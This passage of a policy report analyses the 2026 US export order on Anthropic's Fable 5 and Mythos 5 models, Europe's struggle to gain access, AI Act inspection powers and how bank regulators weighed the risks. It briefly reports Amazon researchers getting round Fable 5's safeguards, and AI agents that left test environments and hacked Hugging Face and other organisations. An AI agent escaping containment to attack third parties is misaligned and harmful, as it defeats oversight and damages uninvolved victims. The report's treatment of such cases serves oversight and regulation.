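On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift it. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process in the Act. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

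### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A US official gave Axios another reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

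These reasons would justify different responses abroad. If the bypass gave ordinary users the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, bank supervisors everywhere needed to know at once, because Fable 5 had been public for three days. If Washington mainly wanted time to secure its own systems, the order was weak evidence that the bypass was serious. Katayama, Japan's finance minister, had to speak publicly on 16 June without knowing which reason applied. She said the brief release might have increased the risk and that Japan had to consider the worst case, but the US had given it no official explanation, according to the Financial Services Agency.

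Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, supported this with tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

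Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it was losing sales and preparing to go public. More than 80 security specialists supported its position in an open letter. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the American safety institute, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of a government test. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether this bypass was dangerous, and the government published no finding to the contrary.

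Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. That may have worsened the dispute, but the government's new caution extended beyond Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. How much warning Anthropic had is also unclear. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. Both accounts could be true if the request came after the launch.

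### Whether the order covered Mythos Preview

News reports differed on whether foreign organisations could still use the older Mythos Preview. The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that the order had halted South Korea's part in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described European participants losing access without notice. But Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing members still had access to the preview.

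The order did not formally cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the order applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not affect access to any of its other models. The four members of Congress named the same two models in their letter. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, confirmed that they still had access to the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

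At least some foreign organisations lost access or the prospect of it. Anthropic withdrew its invitation to the EU's cyber agency, and by 24 June the Mythos service was down in Japan. The South Korean companies were not yet actively using the model, so they probably lost time more than results.

Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the preview. It may have applied the order cautiously to an older model with similar abilities. It had already removed one foreign member without any order. Shortly after Glasswing expanded abroad on 2 June, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke access for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, over alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denies. Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

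### The terms of the lifting

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

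Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

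Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when American partners did. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for international members of Glasswing. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and threat reports before publication. It made no similar promise to other governments in its announcement.

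### Reactions abroad

Britain's long record of testing American models had not protected its access, so it asked for an exemption. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and administration officials indicated that any change would more likely apply globally, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The officials' prediction was broadly right.

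Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake for countries not to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). South Korea's science ministry said it was still establishing the facts.

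The G7 leaders met in France that week and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models. President Emmanuel Macron argued that Washington would gain from wider access, since nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders also asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, which would be useful but did not require Washington to give anyone access to a model.

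Little evidence suggests that the order changed governments' plans, though it strengthened some arguments. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI developer. The Commission had recently proposed laws to build up European cloud computing, AI and chips, but officials could not have drafted them in the five days between the order and the end of the summit. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* treats the order as reinforcing an existing view that the US was unreliable.

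Several governments moved closer to the US or its companies instead. South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic around 17 June, while both models were offline. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI technology, even though Washington was still restricting their access to models (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Katayama wanted faster testing, and she wanted Japan to get the best terms Washington offered anyone. Few governments had their own alternative to Mythos 5 that summer.

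### What regulators could no longer check

A regulator that loses access to a model can still use the results of tests it has already run, but it cannot repeat those tests or investigate a new claim. Japan had very little earlier testing to rely on. Katayama said on 16 June, two weeks after announcing access, that the country was still setting up its testing environment. AISI was in a better position because it had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But no one reported an exception for foreign safety institutes, so on its face the order required a licence before AISI could examine the reported bypass on the model itself.

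During those 18 days, most new evidence about the safeguards had to come from Anthropic or the US government, the two sides in the dispute. CAISI could test the old classifiers and the new one, but foreign supervisors could not.

With Amazon's report, a foreign institute could have investigated one part of the dispute without access to Fable 5. It could have given the same code to Kimi K2.7 or another available model and checked whether that model found the same flaws. If the model found them, the bypass had added little to what attackers could already do. A regulator in this position should therefore ask for the underlying report as well as access to the model.

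A regulator that has just gained access should also run its most important tests first and keep the full records. It should repeat the tests on an open-weight model, so that it still has a baseline for judging the next announcement if it loses access.

### Whether allies have assured access

By early December 2026, no published US rule or agreement appeared to guarantee allied regulators access to frontier models. Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty in September about the programme that gave companies early access to such models.

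By mid-October the White House had dropped its September request to hold new models back from British testers. The EU's cyber agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. In both cases allies could get access, but they had no right to keep it. The administration had not published its framework for new models by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

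In November the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica. The others were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They agreed to do more against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Neither account mentions a promise of access to models, which Britain and Japan had sought from Washington that summer.

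## Germany and the European Union: requests for access and powers to inspect

In April 2026 the European Union had no access to Claude Mythos Preview and no power it could use to demand access. By September its cyber agency was testing a stronger Anthropic model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could order AI developers to hand over documents and open their models to inspection. The agency got access by negotiating for about three months. Lawyers disagree about whether the new powers cover a model that its developer announces but does not sell in Europe.

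### Germany's warning

Claudia Plattner heads the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's national cyber agency. Within four days of Anthropic's announcement, she said she expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". BSI had not tested the model but had learned something about how it worked from talks with the developers, according to the dpa news agency report *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Plattner said BSI took Anthropic's claims very seriously and that they raised questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

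Plattner disclosed both the talks and the lack of a test, so companies that read her warning could judge how much weight to give it. Her forecast has also been fairly accurate. The number of published software flaws rose sharply from May, although other AI tools probably contributed.

Politico surveyed eight European cyber agencies and found that only BSI was in contact with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic*, a summary on the German technology news site heise. Some EU authorities had received partial information. Politico found that only Britain's AI Security Institute had direct access to the model.

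### What the bank supervisors said

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, made a more cautious statement on 16 April. It told financial firms to prepare for "the possibility" that someone would soon discover vulnerabilities the firms would have to fix quickly, according to Sims's Reuters report, *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities*. The advice applied whether or not Anthropic's claims were accurate. But the statement gave no deadline or specific steps, so a bank could have agreed with it without changing anything.

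Kolja Gabriel of the German Banking Association told Reuters that security firms were using Mythos "in a controlled manner" to fix flaws, and that he expected a series of software updates soon. His members could prepare by having enough staff to install the updates, but they could not check how the security firms were using the model.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, was gathering information about Mythos and planned to ask banks how well prepared they were. Its supervisors would ask in their regular conversations with bank staff and had not scheduled a special meeting with top management, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026).

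The ECB's method had some advantages over the US Treasury's urgent meeting with bank chiefs. It was less likely to alarm customers, and a bank's security staff usually know better than its chief executive how long patches take. However, chief executives can approve a larger budget the same day. The ECB had already made technology risk a priority for 2026 to 2028, so it could ask these questions without relying on Anthropic's claims.

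### The Bundesbank's case for wider access

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more concerned about who had access to the model. Its president, Joachim Nagel, said on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). JPMorgan was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners.

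Suppose a bank in New York has access to Mythos and a bank in Frankfurt does not. Both run the same operating system, and each has written its own payment software. If the maker of the operating system uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, both banks get the patch. But only the New York bank can use the model to search its own payment software for flaws. If criminals later obtain a similar model, the Frankfurt bank is more exposed, and its business customers have a reason to move their money.

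Nagel's argument is therefore stronger for software that a bank writes or adapts itself than for products that many banks share. He also wanted to prevent misuse of the technology, which is harder if more people can use it, and each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal. The phrase "all relevant institutions" does not specify how many institutions should get the model, and the ECB alone directly supervises more than a hundred banks.

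A week later, Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, proposed that the Commission and European governments officially ask the company, "or rather the United States", for access to the model, Canepa reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*. Theurer said that banks understood the threat, but without the model they could not test which vulnerabilities it could find.

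Theurer also warned that companies might come to depend on state help to get such technology. The US export order in June confirmed his expectation that Washington would matter.

### From the first request to a working model

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The planned date was seven weeks after the announcement and a month after Theurer's appeal, though the Commission had been in contact with the company since April.

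Around 1 June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides then had to agree how ENISA would keep its access secure. An ENISA source said the offer was not yet confirmed. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer but said Mythos was only one of a new wave of powerful models.

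The US issued its order on 12 June, before ENISA could use the model. On 1 July, the day after the US lifted its controls, the Commission acknowledged that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic on 14 July. They had invited Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico the hearing made it clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". The members wanted to know who would decide whether Europeans could use an Anthropic model, and Greenberg could say only that the company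 was working with the US government on a predictable framework.

Greenberg also said that competing developers would probably have models with similar hacking abilities within months. If he was right, an agreement with Anthropic alone would soon be out of date, and ENISA would need a way to get access to each new model. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the Commission's AI Office, told the same hearing that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI included a "blueprint" for organising access and choosing trusted users. The blueprint can set out which Europeans should get access first, but it cannot oblige a foreign developer to grant it.

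On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

The US order had been in force for only 18 of the roughly 100 days since Anthropic's offer, so it explains only part of the delay. Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with Washington after the controls ended, and it spent months negotiating with the EU over how far ENISA could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Public accounts do not show which of these caused the longer delay.

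The model ENISA received, Mythos 5, was stronger than Mythos Preview but was no longer Anthropic's best. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, and ENISA did not have it. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. No public statement since September seems to report that ENISA has received Mythos 5.1 or describe what it found with Mythos 5.

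### How the AI Act's powers work

ENISA got its access by agreement and has no power to regulate AI developers. The Commission has that power under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these duties began to apply in August 2025, but that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

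Every developer the Act covers must document its models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, because these models may pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The risks include hacking and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

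The Commission can enforce these duties in four steps:

1. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical records a developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an online interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
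3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying duties.

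The Commission can also hear from people who do not speak for the company. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it can interview a developer's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a developer had exaggerated a model's abilities, or hidden a dangerous one, could therefore tell a regulator directly. A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a risk.

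A bank supervisor who must decide by next week whether to warn banks cannot wait for the Commission to request documents, find them inadequate and then arrange a test. The Commission's powers are more useful for later questions, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well as its developer has said.

Inspections also require people who know how to test a frontier model. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. McNeil described a further 38 people as a newly launched team, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the 2027 budget. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said in June that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.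 A safety team of 38 could examine a few models closely, but probably not every new release.

### A model announced but not sold in Europe

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Announcing a model does not place it on the market. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges.

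On this reading, the Commission probably could not have demanded access to Mythos Preview in April even if its powers had been in force. All eleven launch partners were American companies, and heise described the EU authorities as formally powerless. The main uncertainty is whether any of the partners' European staff used the model, or whether any of the 40 or so organisations Anthropic did not name were in the EU.

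The answer probably changed in early June, when Anthropic extended the programme to more than 15 countries. If Anthropic gave the model to even one company in the EU, it supplied the model for use there, even though it was covering much of that use with free credits and the public could not buy the model.

Developers also use their best models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. Pistillo argues that the Act may cover this kind of use, and finds one line of reasoning more persuasive than the others:

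- A developer "puts into service" an AI system when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. An engineer in a European office who writes software with an in-house coding assistant would be an example.
- The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system and put that system into service.
- The duties for general-purpose models would then apply to the model inside the coding assistant, even though no customer had ever used it.

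This reading has weaknesses. The same passage of the preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A preamble can help courts interpret a law, but it cannot create a duty by itself. Pistillo acknowledges that the question remains open because the Act does not clearly mention internal use. This reading also would not help the Commission if only staff in the United States used the model.

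The table applies these definitions to five situations.

| What the developer does | Do the duties for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests a new model in its US laboratory, before any other use | Probably not |
| Lets its US staff use the model for ordinary work | Doubtful, because the use is outside the EU |
| Lets staff in an EU office use it for ordinary work | Arguably, on Pistillo's reading |
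| Gives it to a few chosen customers in the EU | Probably |
| Sells it to the public in the EU | Yes |

The Commission may have another way to get access to a restricted model. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, the public version. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, the Commission can argue that the underlying model is on the market and demand to test it. There is no public record of the Commission trying this before ENISA got access to Mythos 5.

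A developer can probably avoid these duties for its most dangerous model by keeping that model entirely out of Europe. Threatening a sales ban also has no force if the developer isn't selling the model in the EU. Yet a European bank could still be harmed if someone stole the model or misused it elsewhere. A foreign government could also block access. If the US export order had still been in force in August, Anthropic could not have given European testers access to Mythos 5 without breaking American law, even if the Commission had demanded it.

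### What the research exemption covers

Article 2(6), one of the AI Act's two exemptions for research, excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The exemption would cover a university model that only predicts the shapes of proteins, but not a commercial model that also writes software for paying customers.

Article 2(8) is more important for a company like Anthropic. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before anyone puts the model on the market or into service. This exemption normally covers tests of how well an unfinished model can hack. Pistillo concludes that such early testing arguably falls outside the Act, but that the Act could apply once the developer starts using the model internally, unless its sole purpose is scientific research.

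The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A developer whose model accidentally gets out of a test environment and breaks into a real company was not running such a trial, so it could argue that the exemption still applies.

The Commission's better argument concerns models that are on the EU market or enter it later. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to managing these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer that sells a model in Europe may therefore have to explain how it handled that model in the laboratory.

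Both sides have reasonable concerns about the scope of the research exemption. A very broad exemption could let a developer call almost anything research until the day of release, while a very narrow one could leave the Commission supervising every experiment in a Californian laboratory, including those on models that are never released.

### The planned investigations

The Commission is now testing these limits in a case about the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. AI agents had left test environments and hacked Hugging Face and three other organisations.

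By 9 September the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, asking some developers of the most advanced models about security, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the developers, but said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close dialogue with them. This gives developers a reason to cooperate early. It also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the Commission has learned, since informal conversations may leave no formal record.

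Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October. The Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). It also asked about outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. It is unclear whether they had received the requests reported in September or separate ones.

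Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relayed the Euronews report. In April, European authorities that wanted more detail than Anthropic had given could only ask for it, whereas in October the Commission could require an answer and fine a company that gave a misleading one.

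On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites unnamed people who said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

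The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could get round the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. This fits the wording of Article 55 quite well, provided the Act covers the models involved. A developer that was already selling one of the models in the EU at the time of the test would struggle to argue that the test came before the model reached the market. The company's defence would be much stronger if the model had never been released.

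The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. This matters because the Act's stricter duties concern risks to the Union. A break-in at a German company would be stronger evidence of such a risk than one that affected only Americans, though the Commission could still argue that the next victim might be European.

The companies may also have a defence based on timing. They disclosed the incidents before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect. The underlying duties had applied for a year by then, so the Commission can reasonably ask whether the companies met them. A company could still object to a fine for something it did before 2 August, but its objection would be weaker if it left the same problem unfixed afterwards.

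Using its new powers is also politically awkward for the Commission. In July, after the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. The Commission still needs the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models ENISA tests by agreement. But campaigners had urged it to use the powers early. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

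If the Commission fines either company, that company can appeal to the EU's courts. The judges could then have to decide how far the research exemption extends, which the Commission cannot settle on its own.

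## Over-reaction, under-reaction and the developer's interest

Bank supervisors had days to respond to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, whereas the European Commission can take months to decide whether a developer has broken the law. Most of what the supervisors knew about the model came from its developer, which hoped to sell models like it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that month that regulators who write rules too early may miss the target and distort how the technology develops, while those who wait too long may find that things "get out of control", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*.

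### Judging a decision by what was knowable

An authority over-reacts when its response imposes a burden clearly too large for the risk, judged on the evidence available at the time, and under-reacts when it clearly does too little. In *Policy overreaction*, the political scientist Maor (2012) argued that research on policy success and failure had neglected policies that do "too much" or come "too soon". Maor linked such policies to overconfidence, because people trust their intuitions too much, but also covered officials who assess the information accurately. For example, a supervisor could read a test result correctly and still order banks to do more than the result justified.

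Some over-reactions are deliberate. Maor (2021) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that leaders who are vulnerable to voters may choose to over-react, although scholars have tended to treat over-reactions as mistakes. A minister who calls bank chiefs to an urgent meeting gets some protection from blame whether or not the banks become any safer. The urgency of a meeting may therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

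Judging a regulator's response by the evidence available at the time means ignoring what happened later. Suppose a supervisor put the chance of a serious wave of attacks at 10% and asked banks to spend a few days finding their oldest systems. The request would be sensible even if no attacks followed, and a supervisor who ignored the same risk would be lucky if its banks escaped.

When AISI published its test of Mythos Preview on 13 April, it disclosed that the simulated network had no defenders. Ignorance would not excuse an authority that cited the test in May without mentioning this, because its staff could have read the page in a few minutes.

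### When a precaution is worth its cost

Meteorologists have long used a rule for deciding when a frost forecast justifies protecting a crop, and it also works for AI warnings. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *C* the cost of a measure, and *L* the loss the measure would prevent if the harm occurred. A supervisor who acts pays *C* for certain, while one who does nothing loses *pL* on average, so acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C/L*.

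Suppose a foreign lab announces a model that can break into the remote-access software used by a country's 200 banks. The supervisor considers three measures separately. The amounts are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory to install overdue patches and close unused connections | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| Emergency programme that moves staff from other work to patching | $150 million | $500 million | 30% |
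| Ban on the remote-access software until its makers have checked it | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 80% |

The advisory costs each bank $50,000 in staff time, so even a small chance of attack justifies it. If the true cost were five times higher, a 10% chance would still be enough. Authorities could therefore reasonably issue advisories in April without having tested the model. The ban would cut staff off from their work and some customers off from their accounts, so the supervisor would need to be at least 80% sure of an attack before imposing it.

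Banning the AI model itself would be even worse. Criminals would ignore the ban, so it would prevent almost none of the loss. It would cost more than it could save, so it would not be justified even if the loss were certain. But Taiwan and Australia gave up little when they banned DeepSeek from government devices, because their staff could use other chatbots.

Using the whole loss that an attack might cause overstates *L*. A financial crisis could cost trillions, which would make almost any precaution look cheap. But an instruction to install patches faster prevents only the attacks that a patch would have stopped, and most of the flaws Anthropic had found had no patch yet.

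The rule can be demanding. People in Japan reportedly estimated that countermeasures would cost several hundred billion yen. At a probability of 20%, spending ¥300 billion breaks even only if it would prevent ¥1.5 trillion of losses. This threshold is lower if some of the money paid for repairs the banks should have made anyway.

A bank that does this calculation for itself may also do too little. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, points out that when many institutions share the same code, a firm that finds and reports a flaw gets only part of the benefit. Suppose finding a flaw costs a bank $1 million and, in an attack, would save that bank $2 million and other banks a further $8 million. The bank would act only if it put the chance of an attack above 50%, but for the system as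 a whole, acting is worthwhile above 10%. This is a good reason for a supervisor to push banks to do more than they would on their own.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement, so a supervisor considering an expensive measure could have waited for them at little risk while attackers did not have the model. And some losses, such as the failure of a large bank, are so hard to recover from that a supervisor may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid them.

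### How alarm spread from Washington

A supervisor needs a probability to use this rule, and in April many officials probably formed theirs partly by listening to each other. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein describe how this can go wrong. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples. Each public statement about a danger makes it easier to recall, so more people find the danger plausible and repeat the statement. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

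A belief about a danger can spread through two motives. People who know little about the danger may adopt the belief because others seem to hold it, which is an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people express the belief to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately think. A bank supervisor could easily have both motives, since no official wants to be the only one who gave no warning before an attack.

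The same habit of mind can produce under-reaction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) note in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that availability can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether relevant events come to mind. Perhaps the earlier jump in hacking ability with Claude Opus 4.6 caused so little official concern because it came without a dramatic announcement.

The spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank brought finance ministers, central bankers and regulators to Washington the week after US officials had warned bank chiefs about Mythos. Most policymakers had expected, until just over a week earlier, to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the discussions, The Irish Times reported. Bailey called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, spoke of "immense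 risks". Katz had been chief of staff to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary who had led the meeting with the banks.

Few of the foreign officials had evidence of their own, because most European regulators had not been able to test the model. An executive at a big European bank was more careful than many of them, saying, "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," and adding that it was too early to know.

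The US banks trying the model had first-hand evidence. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". The report of his remark doesn't give the number of flaws or their severity. A foreign supervisor could conclude that a well-funded bank took the findings seriously, but not much more.

On 24 April Japan's finance minister based her own warning on discussions at the G7, the G20 and the IMF. By May, Bailey was warning that frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. In June the IMF published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026). The main danger it describes is the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how far the damage spreads. That argument depends on how closely banks are connected as well as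 on any particular model, so it would hold even if Anthropic had exaggerated.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for financial risks that cross borders. At his request, Anthropic agreed in May to brief finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses the model had found in the financial system, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026). A briefing could give officials valuable detail, but Anthropic would still be the source. Because the FSB's members include China as well as the United States, Anthropic may have limited what it was willing to share about unpatched flaws.

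On 31 August the FSB published Bailey's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). The previous two letters had focused on other subjects, including the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. A company's announcement had helped move AI to the top of the agenda in under five months.

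This looks quite like an informational cascade, but that does not make it foolish. Kuran and Sunstein stress that people with little information often do well to follow others, and that a surge of attention can get neglected problems fixed. In Australia, for example, the announcement got company directors interested in the slow patching their regulator had already found.

Views still differed on 1 June, when Reuters wrote that early fears about Mythos enabling attacks "now seem overstated" (Foo (2026), in *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*). Reuters gave no reason, so this view is no better supported than the warnings it contradicted.

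### One institute behind many warnings

The warnings continued over the summer. On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, and the Bank of England both published reports about frontier AI, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The reports reached similar conclusions, but whether they count as separate confirmations depends on where their evidence came from.

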